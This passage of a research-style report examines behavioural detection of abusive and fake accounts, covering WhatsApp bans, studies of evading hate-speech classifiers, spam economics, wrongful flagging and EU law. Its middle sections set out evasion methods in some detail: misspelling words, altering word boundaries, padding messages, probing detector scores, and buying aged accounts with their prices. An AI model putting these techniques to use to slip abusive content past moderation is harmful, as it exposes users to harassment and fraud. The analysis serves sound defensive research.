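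The fall from over 75% in 2019 to 24% in India in October 2026 doesn't show that WhatsApp's automatic detection has got worse, because the two figures measure different things. The 2019 figure was worldwide, covered only bulk and automated accounts, and counted those banned without a recent report. The Indian figure covers breaches of Indian law and of any of WhatsApp's terms, and apparently counts only accounts that had never been reported. Neither figure measures precision or recall. An account banned without a report might belong to a spammer whom WhatsApp caught early, or to somebody who had done nothing wrong.

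The same caution applies to Facebook, where Deep Entity Classification and other systems can also use friendships and public posts. Meta says Facebook removed 1.1 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025 and found 99.9% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only the accounts Facebook removed, so it doesn't show how many fake accounts the company missed.

WhatsApp has disclosed little about newer signals. On 3 August 2026 it locked a number of accounts, including some in India, for a review that it said would typically take 24 hours. According to The Pioneer's *Several WhatsApp users say their accounts 'put under review'* (2026), WhatsApp told users that it was checking their "account activity and device info". The 2019 white paper mentions devices mainly in connection with unauthorised versions of the app, so WhatsApp may be using more information about phones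 than it did then. The Hitavada's *Several WhatsApp users say accounts ‘put under review’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "sometimes we get this wrong". Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp reacts as multiple accounts, including in India, put under review* (2026) pointed out that the company did not explain what had triggered the reviews.

Meta has also started to use behavioural signals to warn possible victims. Scammers sometimes persuade people to link their WhatsApp account to the scammer's device, often by getting them to scan a code. CyberInsider reports that WhatsApp now examines behaviour around each linking request, and if the request looks suspicious, shows the user where it came from and lets them cancel it. WhatsApp can issue a warning on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban, because a mistaken warning delays an innocent user by only a few seconds, while a mistaken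 ban can cut them off from their family or work.

Banning many accounts does not necessarily reduce the number of abusers. In a threat report that mainly covers the first half of 2026, Meta (2026) wrote that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". As the company kept acting against scam compounds in Southeast Asia, it saw signs that their operations were moving to other countries.

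### Governments and account records

When Pfefferkorn published her survey, many governments wanted services to scan content. The European Union and Australia had passed rules on terrorist material that pushed services toward scanning. Canada was considering rules for terrorism and hate speech, and India had adopted rules for depictions of rape. Pfefferkorn objected that providers did not find scanning very useful for most of these types of abuse. She recommended that governments first encourage better reporting tools.

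India and Pakistan have since pressed WhatsApp over phone numbers, which it can check without reading messages. In November 2026, Dunya News' *Meta shuts down 176,000 WhatsApp accounts on PTA's request* (2026) reported that Meta had closed the 176,000 accounts at the request of Pakistan's telecommunications regulator. Accounts on deactivated or recycled numbers had become a major source of fraud in Pakistan.

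India wants to require messaging apps to stop working when the user removes the phone's SIM card. WhatsApp has resisted in private, and the government has given it until 31 December 2026 to comply, according to Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rules, Gets December 31 Ultimatum* (2026), a Reuters report. The company is also fighting the government in court over rules for tracing who first sent a message. India is WhatsApp's largest market, with more than 500 million users.

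The SIM rule would make WhatsApp's registration check last for the life of the account. At present, someone can register with a SIM card, take it out and keep using the account. Under the rule, a scammer with 1,000 accounts would have to keep 1,000 working SIM cards in phones, or find a way to fake them. The rule would not affect a harasser who uses their own phone and number.

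## Why rewriting a message leaves these signals unchanged, and what an abuser must change instead

Scammers can often get past a text classifier by rewording a message, which costs them almost nothing. This is called text-level evasion. Keeping 1,000 SIM cards working, however, is a real expense.

### How text classifiers cope with altered messages

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from four earlier papers and then altered the hateful messages in the test data. They tried three kinds of change: altering the spelling of words, altering where words begin and end, and adding harmless words. A program made all the changes without needing access to the classifiers' inner workings.

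Five of the classifiers examined whole words, and two examined short runs of characters. Combining two of the families had these effects:

| Classifiers | F1 for hateful messages, original wording | F1 after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Five word-based | 0.36 to 0.79 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Character-based, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Character-based, neural network | 0.75 | 0.55 |

A word-based classifier has a fixed vocabulary and treats every word outside it as the same unknown word. If a message contains no words from that vocabulary, the classifier has no basis for judging it. A character-based classifier still finds familiar runs of letters inside an altered word, so it lost less than a third of its score.

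Adding harmless words to a hateful message exploits a different weakness. One hateful sentence makes a message hateful whatever else it contains, but a classifier weighs all the words together, so enough harmless ones can make it label the message harmless. Gröndahl and colleagues recommend searching for the hateful part instead of classifying the whole message.

Retraining the classifiers on altered examples restored much of the lost performance, but it barely helped the word-based ones against one kind of change to word boundaries. Google also seems to have improved its Perspective classifier, which by 2018 gave high scores to most of the altered sentences that had fooled it in 2017. Gröndahl and colleagues then altered the same nine sentences in a new way, and every score fell from at least 0.88 to below 0.40. They didn't test whether people could still read the altered messages, but relied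 on earlier reading research and their own judgement.

They end by noting that none of their alterations would affect a detector based on meta-features about user behaviour. They suggest research on such detectors but did not test one. They took the idea from Schmidt and Wiegand's survey, which had found most kinds of meta-information ineffective, so a detector that rewording cannot fool may still detect abuse poorly.

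In *All You Need is "Leet"*, Kahu and Ahuja (2025) report that their best alteration let 86.8% of hateful tweets evade Perspective. The newest references in the paper date from 2019, so this figure probably describes Perspective as it was then. A tweet counted as evading detection if its score fell below 0.66, although Kahu and Ahuja labelled scores between 0.33 and 0.66 "maybe toxic". The figure also includes tweets for which Perspective returned no score, which a service could send to a moderator. Without them, it is 79.8%. Against HateSonar, an open-source classifier, the same alteration worked on 68.2% of tweets.

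Newer moderation models have improved a little. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2025 study that had tried automatic alterations on hateful text written by language models. On the same 120 texts, the alterations fooled a September 2024 version of OpenAI's newer moderation model about five percentage points less often, on average, than its predecessor. Even the least effective method got 71% of the texts past the newer model. Some of those texts had been borderline to begin with, and the figure was 67% in a fairer sample. The researchers read a small sample of that method's successes and judged 80% to be as hateful as before. If that holds generally, a little over half of the texts got through and were still as hateful as the originals.

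Most of the methods needed more than 100 attempts per text, using the detector's score as a guide each time. Hiding the scores would make this harder, although Becker and colleagues also had some success practising on an imitation of the detector.

General-purpose language models can also act as moderators. GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 86% of the texts in the 2025 dataset, making it about as good as the best specialised detector, but Becker and colleagues tested it only on unaltered text. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on harmful Chinese messages written with altered characters. They found the models "brittle", and their performance fell most when the alteration covered the whole message.

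The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better, since they are good at recognising garbled words. But Kath and colleagues explain that checking every post with a large language model is often too slow and expensive for a big platform, so platforms tend to use smaller models for most posts and keep the large ones for difficult cases. If a small model classifies a disguised message as harmless, the message may never reach the large one.

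### Why the score cannot change

The case for behavioural signals rests on a short argument. Let b stand for the measurements of an account's behaviour, and suppose a detector computes its score from these alone:

s = f(b)

If the account's owner rewords a message without changing b, the score is still f(b) = s, so the decision stays the same as long as the threshold does too.

This follows from logic alone, but it doesn't show that a detector can identify abusive users. The argument holds for any formula f, even a useless one that flags every account created on a Tuesday.

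The argument also assumes that the score uses only b and that rewording a message doesn't change b. The second assumption is safe for account age, but less so for other people's reactions and moderators' deletions, which depend partly on wording. Three common designs violate one of these assumptions or get around them.

Some detectors compute an account's features, such as a count of swear words, from its past messages. Rewording works against these detectors, but with a delay. If the detector counts swear words over the past 30 days, a user who starts disguising them today will have a count of zero in a month. A lifetime total never falls, but it stops growing, and the average per message gradually falls.

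Mixed detectors, which use behaviour and text together, break the first premise. Take the invented formula from earlier, in which behaviour gave kestrel_40718 a total z of 2.53, and add a text classifier that contributes 2.50 when it recognises abuse and 0.20 when it doesn't. Compare kestrel with an invented harasser whose behaviour looks fairly ordinary:

| Account | z from behaviour | z from text | Probability of abuse |
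|---|---|---|---|
| kestrel_40718, plain wording | 2.53 | 2.50 | 0.99 |
| kestrel_40718, disguised wording | 2.53 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Harasser, plain wording | −1.00 | 2.50 | 0.82 |
| Harasser, disguised wording | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector still catches kestrel after rewording but misses the harasser. Adding behaviour to a text classifier therefore protects it only against people whose behaviour would be enough to detect them without the text.

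The third problem comes from training a purely behavioural detector on labels from a text classifier. Suppose there are 1,000 abusive accounts and 400 disguise their wording, so the classifier labels 600 abusive and the other 400 ordinary. If all 1,000 behave alike, the detector learns from contradictory examples and gives less confident predictions for all of them. If the 400 are also careful in other ways, perhaps sending fewer messages from older accounts, the detector learns to treat that behaviour as ordinary.

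The argument still holds for such a detector on any given day, because rewording a message today does not change today's score. But f depends on how abusers worded their messages in the past, and it changes whenever the operator retrains it. Using labels from human moderators avoids most of this dependence on wording, as long as the moderators see the disguised messages.

### A test on Twitter bots

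How much a detector can achieve without text is a question for experiments. Katyal compared the two kinds of signal on his 2,432 Twitter accounts. Alongside the random forest that used 24 features of account history, he trained one on 12 features of text and another on all 36. In the five-part test described earlier, their AUCs were:

- 0.977 for account history;
- 0.830 for text;
- 0.981 for both.

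(Katyal calls the first and last of these statistically indistinguishable, but his own test on held-out accounts finds the small difference between the two detectors significant.)

He then trained the forests on 70% of the accounts and tried two kinds of disguise on the bots among the remaining 730. In the first, a program rewrote the bots' posts to make their surface features resemble those of human posts. A language model would also change the vocabulary and phrasing, so in the second, harsher test he replaced the bots' text measurements with values drawn from human accounts.

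| Input | AUC, original posts | AUC, rewritten posts | AUC, human text values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
| Account history | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

Katyal describes 0.466 as well below chance, but with 314 bots and 416 people it is within the range that random scoring would often produce. A result near chance makes sense because the test had removed nearly everything that distinguished the bots' text. He expects the damage from a real language model to fall between the two tests, but he didn't use one. In the harsher test, the combined detector scored slightly below the one using account history alone, so adding text, which had helped a little before, now made detection slightly worse.

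The figures for account history are all identical because that forest never received the posts, so changing the posts could not alter its output. The informative figure is 0.977, because it measures how well the detector works without text, but there are reasons to think it overstates the value of account history.

The people in the data were unusual. About 46% of the human accounts had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. X had not yet started selling verification, so the badge mostly went to well-known people and organisations. The geometric mean follower count, which limits the influence of a few huge accounts, was roughly 9,800 for humans and 175 for bots. Celebrities are easier to tell from bots than ordinary people are. Removing the badge wouldn't solve this, since follower counts carry much of the same information. When Katyal left out all six profile features, including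 the badge, AUC fell by only 0.001.

The text forest, by contrast, used only 12 simple measurements, such as length and the number of links, taken from a biography and a single post. None of them captured what the words meant. A modern classifier with several posts from each account would probably beat 0.830.

Thirteen of the 24 history features describe the account's names and profile, most of which an operator can choose freely, but these features mattered little. Leaving out the seven name features lowered performance by only 0.001, and so did leaving out the profile features. Rates based on account age and follower counts and ratios are harder to fake, and leaving them out lowered performance by 0.010 and 0.006 respectively. However, the remaining features could partly make up for whichever group was left out.

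The data come from 2017 and 2018, before bots ran on capable language models. Katyal also scored 100 accounts from a 2020 dataset. The highest-scoring ones looked like bots, but the sample had no labels to confirm this. None of these results cover harassers, who are usually people.

### Buying, stealing, waiting and slowing down

Katyal assumes that an operator cannot change an account's history, and he acknowledges that some abusers get around this by buying old accounts, stealing real ones or building up new ones patiently. They can also do less with each account. The invented formula gives an idea of what each option achieves. In the table, kestrel_40718 tries them one at a time. The middle column divides friend requests by the account's whole life, and the last column counts only the nine days in which it was active:

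| What kestrel's owner changes | Probability, lifetime request rate | Probability, recent request rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the wording of messages | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Adds a picture and biography | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Sends 10 requests a day instead of 68 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Opens the account, then waits a year before using it | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Buys a three-year-old account with a full profile | 0.07 | 0.47 |

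(Sending fewer requests also reduces the reports from six to one. Everything else stays the same.)

The two columns differ for old accounts because of averaging: 612 requests spread over three years look like one every other day. Measuring recent activity is an easy fix that raises the bought account's probability from 0.07 to 0.47, but that is still half of what a new account gets. The difference remains because an old account is better evidence of an ordinary user, which is what the buyer pays for.

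There is a large market for such accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 X, Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube accounts for sale at 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157. The asking prices totalled more than $64 million, an average of nearly $1,700 per account, so a few accounts must have been very expensive. These are only asking prices, and many of the accounts came with followers, which a buyer may want for reasons unrelated to avoiding detection.

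A stolen account comes with a real person's friends and habits, so the thief doesn't have to build them up. Beluri and colleagues cite earlier research on Twitter in which most accounts spreading malicious tweets were probably stolen. But the owner or the owner's friends may notice the theft, and the owner may take the account back.

Katyal suggests looking for a break in an account's behaviour in these cases. His example is an account that spends six years on a quiet hobby and then six weeks on coordinated political messages. The change is suspicious even though the account's age and followers are not. Kath and colleagues describe a detector, StyloCPA, that looks for a similar break in writing style, which may indicate that somebody has sold the account or handed it to a program. But StyloCPA has to read messages, and a language model could presumably learn to imitate the previous owner's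 style.

A patient abuser avoids any sudden break in an account's behaviour. Accounts age without any effort, and a language model can now write a year of harmless posts cheaply. Sellers already work this way to some extent, since Beluri and colleagues list harvesting accounts for future fraud among the activities that the marketplaces encourage. Someone who needs 1,000 accounts next week can't wait a year, but they can buy accounts that a seller has already aged.

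Abusers find it harder to arrange an account's connections to other people than its age. Xu and colleagues considered several attacks on Facebook's graph detector that target its training labels or an account's connections. They judged all of these attacks difficult to carry out at scale, but they report no experiments on this.

An abuser can slow down without money or planning, and this works against almost any detector that counts actions. But if kestrel's owner sends 10 requests a day instead of 68 to avoid being flagged, the detector has reduced the abuse even if it never flags the account. The owner would need about seven accounts to reach as many people as before.

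### When abuse stops paying

Whether any of this deters an abuser depends on what each account earns before the service bans it. If an account costs c, sends N messages before the ban and earns v per message on average, then:

profit = N × v − c

The abuse pays only if the account sends more than c / v messages.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduces an index of what sellers charge to pass the phone check that most services require to register a new account. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.08 for Meta and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

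Suppose a spammer persuades one recipient in 10,000 to spend $10, so that v is $0.001. A new account at $0.10 has to send 100 messages to break even. If a language model rewords every message for $0.0001, v falls to $0.0009 and the break-even point rises to 111, so rewording hardly affects the business. A behavioural detector affects it much more. Suppose it bans new accounts after 40 messages, and lets established ones send 100 a day for 90 days before it catches them. Except for the two real prices, all the numbers here are invented:

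| Account | Cost | Messages before the ban | Earnings | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, no behavioural detector | $0.10 | 1,140 | $1.14 | $1.04 |
| New, with detector | $0.10 | 40 | $0.04 | −$0.06 |
| Established, at the median asking price | $157 | 9,000 | $9.00 | −$148.00 |
| Old but without followers, at an invented price | $5 | 9,000 | $9.00 | $4.00 |

With the detector running, a spammer loses money on new accounts and far more on established ones at $157. But the last row shows that if old accounts without an audience sell for $5, spam becomes profitable again, and more so than before. A service that relies on account age therefore needs to know what old accounts sell for, and the median price for accounts with followers may greatly overstate this.

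Governments can influence c. The Cambridge index puts the average price of a phone check at $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with $0.10 in the United Kingdom. Its researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules on photo identification. At the Japanese price, the spammer would need 4,930 messages per account to break even. c also depends on how often the phone checks work. When the researchers tried to register fake American accounts on Facebook, one large seller's checks worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If the first seller gives no refunds, each working account costs almost five times the listed price.

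More lucrative crimes are much harder to make unprofitable. Suppose a fraudster takes $1,000 from one recipient in 2,000, so v is $0.50. A new account then makes $19.90 from its 40 messages, and the established one makes $4,343. The detector still protects people by cutting the number who receive a message from 1,140 to 40, but the fraudster still profits and so has reason to continue.

Attackers also adapt to a detector, so its first results may not last. Xu and colleagues describe a cycle at Facebook in which an attacker finds a method that works, the company blocks it, and the attacker tries variations until one succeeds or continuing is no longer worthwhile. Small trials are therefore misleading, because attackers have no reason to adapt to a detector that covers only a small share of users. Its performance drops once Facebook applies it to everyone. Katyal's AUC of 0.977 has the same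 limitation, since the bots in his data had never faced his detector.

Fake engagement, such as bought likes and comments, seems to have persisted through this cycle so far. Small Wars Journal summarises a 2025 experiment in which researchers bought it on seven major platforms. More than 30,000 inauthentic accounts delivered over 100,000 interactions, and the platforms detected few of them. The accounts averaged only three or four interactions each, so a limit on activity would have caught few of them unless they were also working for other customers.

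The calculation does not apply to someone with a grudge. A man who wants to torment his former partner earns nothing from his messages, so making accounts more expensive would not remove his reason for sending them, and he needs to reach only one person. Suppose he uses his own account, which is six years old and has a full profile and 300 friends, most of whom accepted his requests. The invented formula gives him a probability of less than 0.01, even after she reports him. He can look ordinary without buying, stealing or building anything, or even slowing down.

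If the service bans the abuser anyway, he can open a new account and send 40 messages before the detector reacts, which is enough for his purpose. The risk of losing six years of friends and photographs might deter him more than any fee, but he can avoid that risk by sending the threats from a second account, which costs about ten cents.

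## Wrongly flagged users, privacy and the right to an explanation

A behavioural detector can miss a harasser with an old, ordinary-looking account, and it can also flag people who have done nothing wrong. The share of flagged users who are innocent depends heavily on how rare abuse is. Suppose 1% of a service's 100,000 accounts are abusive, and a detector flags 90% of the abusive accounts and 5% of the others. It flags 900 abusive accounts and 4,950 ordinary ones, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts are abusive.

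In general, if a is the share of accounts that are abusive, r is recall and f is the share of ordinary accounts that the detector flags, then:

precision = a × r / (a × r + (1 − a) × f)

The table keeps r at 0.90 and f at 0.05 and changes only a:

| Share of accounts that are abusive | Where one might find it | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | A balanced research dataset | 95% |
| 11% | The profiles annotated for Ribeiro and colleagues | 69% |
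| 1% | The invented service | 15% |
| 0.1% | A service where this kind of abuse is rarer | 2% |

This detector would have a precision of 95% on a balanced dataset, but an operator who trusts that figure and bans every flagged account will ban more than five innocent people for each abuser.

To reach 95% on the invented service, the detector could flag at most about one in 2,100 ordinary accounts. Most research datasets are too small to measure a rate that low. In a test on 500 ordinary accounts, a detector with that rate would flag none about four times out of five, but a detector several times worse might also flag none.

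Balanced training data also inflates a detector's probabilities. The invented formula gave kestrel_40718 a probability of 0.93, or odds of about 12.6 to 1. If the operator fitted the formula on equal numbers of abusive and ordinary accounts, those odds apply to a population in which half the accounts are abusive. If only 1% are abusive, the odds fall to 12.6 to 99, a probability of 11%.

Even a very precise detector wrongly flags many users on a huge service. *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*, a 2020 Facebook study by Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, estimates that a detector with 99% precision would still wrongly flag hundreds of thousands of users every day on a platform with billions. That implies at least 20 million flags a day, which is high but not implausible, since Facebook removed an average of about 12 million fake accounts a day in late 2025.

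### Whom detectors flag by mistake

Newcomers are especially likely to be wrongly flagged because many detectors treat new accounts as suspicious. Suppose somebody moves abroad, joins a social network and sends 80 friend requests to old classmates in two days. So far 24 have accepted, and the profile has no picture or biography. The invented formula gives this person a probability of 0.72. The same behaviour from a two-year-old account would give 0.19 if the formula counted only recent requests.

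Newcomers also have little activity that could show they are genuine. Kozlov and colleagues built programs to recognise real users among accounts that Facebook had suspected and then let back in. One program recognised 64% of the real users. A faster one, which monitored the accounts for about a fifth as long, recognised 36%. The researchers attribute the drop to having less time to collect signs of genuine use, though the faster program also used fewer signals.

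Very active people resemble spammers on any simple count, and they resemble Twitter's hateful users too. A rule based on an accurate average can also flag the wrong people. In Ribeiro and colleagues' repost network, the median hateful user was more central than the median ordinary user, but the 970 most central users by one measure were all ordinary. A rule that treated users as more suspicious the higher they scored on that measure would have ranked those 970 people as the most suspicious.

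People connected to abusers may be their relatives, critics or targets. For example, a hypothetical journalist reposts hateful posts to expose them. She has reposted nine accounts, six of which use listed hate terms and repost nobody. Under the diffusion rule described earlier, her score after two rounds is 0.66, higher than the 0.56 of account B, which had used a listed term itself.

Such links are common. In the Twitter data, posts by users whom annotators had judged hateful made up 2.86% of ordinary users' reposts and 41.5% of hateful users' reposts. But the annotators had judged eight times as many users ordinary as hateful, so if both groups reposted equally often, ordinary users made more than a third of the annotated users' reposts of hateful accounts. Ribeiro and colleagues used the 3,471 neighbours of hateful users as a rough stand-in for hateful users in some of their comparisons.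 That is reasonable for comparing averages, but it would be unfair to judge any individual neighbour this way.

Detectors can also fail for groups whose habits differ from those in the training data. Nearly half the humans in Katyal's bot study had a verified badge, so a detector trained on them may treat having thousands of followers as a sign of being human. Habits also vary between languages, as profile settings did in Unsvåg and Gambäck's data.

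Few studies measure how error rates differ between groups. Antonakaki and Ioannidis report the clearest figures, which range from zero to 30% across groups of Telegram channels, but these come from a detector that compared the meaning of posts. Similar figures for purely behavioural detectors are hard to find. Facebook records the country, device and age of people who go through its verification checks, but Kozlov and colleagues publish no results for these groups.

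An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a tenth of the people on the invented service belong to a minority with unusual habits. If the detector wrongly flags 15% of non-abusive users in the minority and 3.9% of those in the majority, the overall rate is still 5%. If abuse is equally common in both groups, about 19% of the flags are correct for the majority and 6% for the minority.

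### Punishing people for their context

Ribeiro and colleagues raise an objection of principle to their own approach, which would remain even if detectors made fewer mistakes. A service that judges users instead of posts could suspend someone for "contextual" factors rather than for anything specific the person wrote. Ribeiro and colleagues add that a model with a hidden bias, used without human supervision, could do great damage to certain groups and suppress their right to free speech.

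This objection is more serious when the behaviour itself breaks no rule. A service can reasonably forbid sending 100 messages in 15 seconds, whatever the messages contain. But having a nine-day-old account, or friends whose accounts are new, breaks no rule and is only evidence that the user may have broken one. The objection is therefore weak for spam and strong for hate speech, where the offence is what somebody expressed.

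In their 2021 review, Mishra and colleagues set out five considerations for anyone who uses information about users to detect abuse:

- Avoid simple inferences from personal traits such as gender or race, which can lead a detector to treat everyone in a group alike.
- Check datasets for bias, including whether they cover only some kinds of people.
- Consider whether outsiders can observe what the detector has learned about a community.
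- Consider whether publishing the profiles or the trained model would expose people.
- State the purpose clearly, and prefer using information about users to judge comments over using it to label the users themselves.

They worry that some outsiders might notice that the detector tends to uphold complaints about a certain community. Those outsiders could then report the community's harmless comments and get them removed.

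Judging comments rather than labelling users limits the punishment. Mishra and colleagues fear that a platform might exclude a labelled user even from conversations meant to repair the harm. But if the platform considers who wrote a comment, it may remove one person's sentence and leave up the same sentence from someone else, which is also unfair. Nor can judging comments deal with a fake account that has posted nothing.

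People who share demographic traits tend to connect with one another, as Mishra and colleagues note in their review, so a social graph can reveal someone's ethnicity or religion even if the operator never records it. This casts doubt on their argument that patterns learned from a graph are a safer basis for generalising than traits like gender or race.

### Responses short of a ban

Ribeiro and colleagues answer their own objection by saying that a model can find possible abusers for people to assess. Even an imprecise detector is useful for this. On the invented service, moderators would find one abuser per 100 accounts if they checked at random, and one per 6.5 if they checked only flagged accounts. But they would probably have to read messages to decide whether someone is abusive, and an encrypted service can't do that without a user report.

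A service can also act on a suspicion without deciding that it is true, for instance by limiting how many friend requests an account can send. Let b be the benefit of a response when the account is abusive, c its cost when the account is ordinary, and p the probability of abuse. The response is worthwhile on average if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means:

p > c / (b + c)

With invented values:

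| Response | Cost to an ordinary user, relative to the benefit against an abuser | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| A short puzzle | 0.05 | 5% |
| A limit of 20 friend requests a day | 0.25 | 20% |
| A phone check | 0.5 | 33% |
| A ban without human review | 19 | 95% |

Flagged accounts on the invented service have an average probability of 15% of being abusive, which justifies the puzzle but none of the other responses. The operator could still use the other responses on accounts with higher probabilities, provided that those probabilities take into account how rare abuse is.

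Kozlov and colleagues give practical reasons for such checks at Facebook. When the company suspects that an account is fake, it can block access until the owner passes one or more challenges, such as solving a puzzle that is hard for software or entering a code sent to a phone. A real person can recover the account this way without persuading a moderator. A service can also set harder challenges when its detectors rate an account as more likely to be fake.

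The study aimed to find out whether changes to the challenges helped real people or fake accounts. Counting the accounts that passed would not show this, so reviewers examined samples of them. In September 2018, about 25% belonged to real users, 33% were abusive and 42% showed too little activity to classify. The paper gives these shares indirectly, as the precision that random labelling would achieve. Facebook had therefore wrongly suspected the owners of at least a quarter of the accounts that passed, and the challenges had also let many abusers back in.

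Facebook counted how many accounts dropped out at each step, but the study doesn't show how many belonged to real users who had been wrongly flagged. The counts don't distinguish someone who gives up because they have lost their old phone number from a spammer who moves on to another account. Phone and identity checks may also be hardest on people who share a phone or have no documents.

Because human review was slow, Facebook also trained a program to imitate the reviewers. In May 2019, when the program classified an account as real, the reviewers agreed 61% of the time. The program was useful for comparing two versions of a challenge, but it would be a poor basis for deciding an individual user's case.

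### Learning from past suspensions

A service that trains its detector on its own past suspensions may repeat its mistakes without noticing. Twitter, for instance, had suspended only 96 of the 544 hateful users in Ribeiro and colleagues' data, along with 40 of the 4,427 ordinary ones. A detector that copied Twitter's decisions perfectly would score 100% if researchers tested it against those decisions. Against the annotators' judgements, its precision would be 0.71, its recall 0.18 and its F1 0.28. (Some of the 40 may have been spammers, whom Twitter was right to suspend although they weren't hateful.)

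The mistakes can also grow each time the detector is retrained. Suppose two language communities have 100 abusive accounts each, but the moderators read one language much better. They suspend 60 abusers in that community and 20 in the other. A detector trained on these suspensions learns that habits typical of the first community are suspicious, so it sends moderators more accounts from there. The moderators then find more abusers in the first community because they check more of its accounts, and the next version of the detector learns from an even more lopsided record.

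Reviewing a random sample of all accounts, as Facebook did when it evaluated Deep Entity Classification, avoids this circularity because the detector doesn't choose which accounts reviewers see. Appeals help less, since many wrongly banned people never appeal. At Facebook, a third of the accounts that passed a verification challenge were abusive, so passing one doesn't show that a user is innocent.

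### Unread messages and recorded contacts

The main privacy argument for behavioural signals is that a service can use them without reading anyone's messages. Pfefferkorn makes this point against officials who claim that end-to-end encryption prevents companies from acting against abuse.

A record of contacts can reveal a great deal even without the messages' contents. An ordinary person's log might show when they messaged a cancer clinic, a divorce lawyer and a crisis helpline, and internet addresses give a rough idea of where they were. The service also has to collect these records from everybody, because it doesn't know in advance who is abusive.

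How much a detector intrudes on privacy depends on the kind of signal it uses. To measure how fast an account sends friend requests, a service needs only a running count, not a record of who received them. Detecting accounts that act together requires a log of actions and their times, which SynchroTrap compared over a week. A graph detector needs a record of who is connected to whom, including the friends of friends of people under no suspicion. Connections are also among the hardest signals for abusers to fake, so the detectors that are hardest to evade tend to need the most revealing records.

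Mishra and colleagues argue that profiles of users become more specific as detection researchers move from hand-chosen features to social graphs, and that releasing these profiles could identify people and expose their beliefs. The same information could leak from a company.

Many services, including most of those in Pfefferkorn's survey, scan content and also use records of users' behaviour, so behavioural detection adds to what the company examines. The privacy argument for behavioural detection is strongest for encrypted services and for detectors that need only counts.

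### What EU law requires

Two EU laws matter most when software restricts someone's account: the Digital Services Act, which covers content moderation, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the Digital Services Act as in force. The text published by the Council of the EU contains these duties:

| When | What the service must do | Which services |
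|---|---|---|
| In its terms | Describe its moderation tools, including algorithms and human review | All online intermediaries |
| When it restricts an account | Give clear, specific reasons, including the facts it relied on, the rule broken, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision | Those that store users' content |
| For at least six months afterwards | Accept complaints free of charge, and have qualified staff supervise the decisions on them | Online platforms, except small firms |
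| If the dispute continues | Engage with a certified outside body, which costs the user little or nothing but cannot impose a settlement | Online platforms, except small firms |
| Every year | Publish indicators of its automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate | All online intermediaries, except small firms |

Under this Act, software may make the first decision, but a platform may not rely on software alone to answer a complaint. A platform must also suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after warning them. It must judge each case individually and consider both the number of illegal posts and their share of the person's total posts. Considering the share gives some protection to very active users, who might reach any fixed limit on illegal posts simply by posting a lot.

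The Act fits purely behavioural decisions less well. A service must give reasons when it imposes a restriction because information the user provided is illegal or breaks its terms. A service might argue that someone who sent friend requests too quickly provided no such information. The user could answer that the duty applies "regardless of why or how" the service imposed the restriction. The Act also defines online platforms as services that spread information to the public, so its rules on complaints probably don't cover purely private messaging, where services may depend most on behavioural signals.

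The Act also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content" from the duty to give reasons. A user wrongly flagged as a spammer is still entitled to reasons, but may never get them because the service believes the exemption applies.

The GDPR may help in such cases, because its rules on automated decisions don't depend on what the person posted. Under Article 22, software alone can make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. A permanent ban from a service that someone uses for work would probably count as significant, but a ten-second puzzle probably wouldn't. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest it. Article 15 lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision and its likely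 consequences.

Courts have begun to apply both laws. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes a case that the legal academic Danny Mekić brought against X in Amsterdam. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, X's software had flagged one of his tweets as a possible violation of its policy against child abuse, and X restricted his account without telling him. He learned of this when other users reported that they couldn't find him. X argued that the Digital Services Act did not require it to give him reasons, because it had hidden his whole account and not just the tweet. The court disagreed and awarded him damages in July 2024.

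The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that a day earlier, the same court had ordered X to answer Mekić's requests for data under the GDPR or pay €4,000 a day. The answer had to include the factors behind the automated decision. In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to give a user extensive access to personal data after a temporary automated restriction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* describes a ruling by a court in Ghent against Meta for failing to disclose an automated decision and its logic. Mekić's restriction began with a tweet, so his case doesn't settle what a service owes someone it restricts for behaviour alone.

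The GDPR may change. In October 2026 the Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on simplifying data protection and privacy rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the states want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current rules still apply.

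Giving reasons is easy for some behavioural detectors and hard for others. A service could tell the newcomer in the example: "You sent 80 friend requests in two days from a new account, so our software has limited you to 20 a day." That message gives a spammer little new information and is far more useful than the vague notices WhatsApp sent in August 2026. Mishra and colleagues suggest choosing the main reason from a prepared list, which could work here too.

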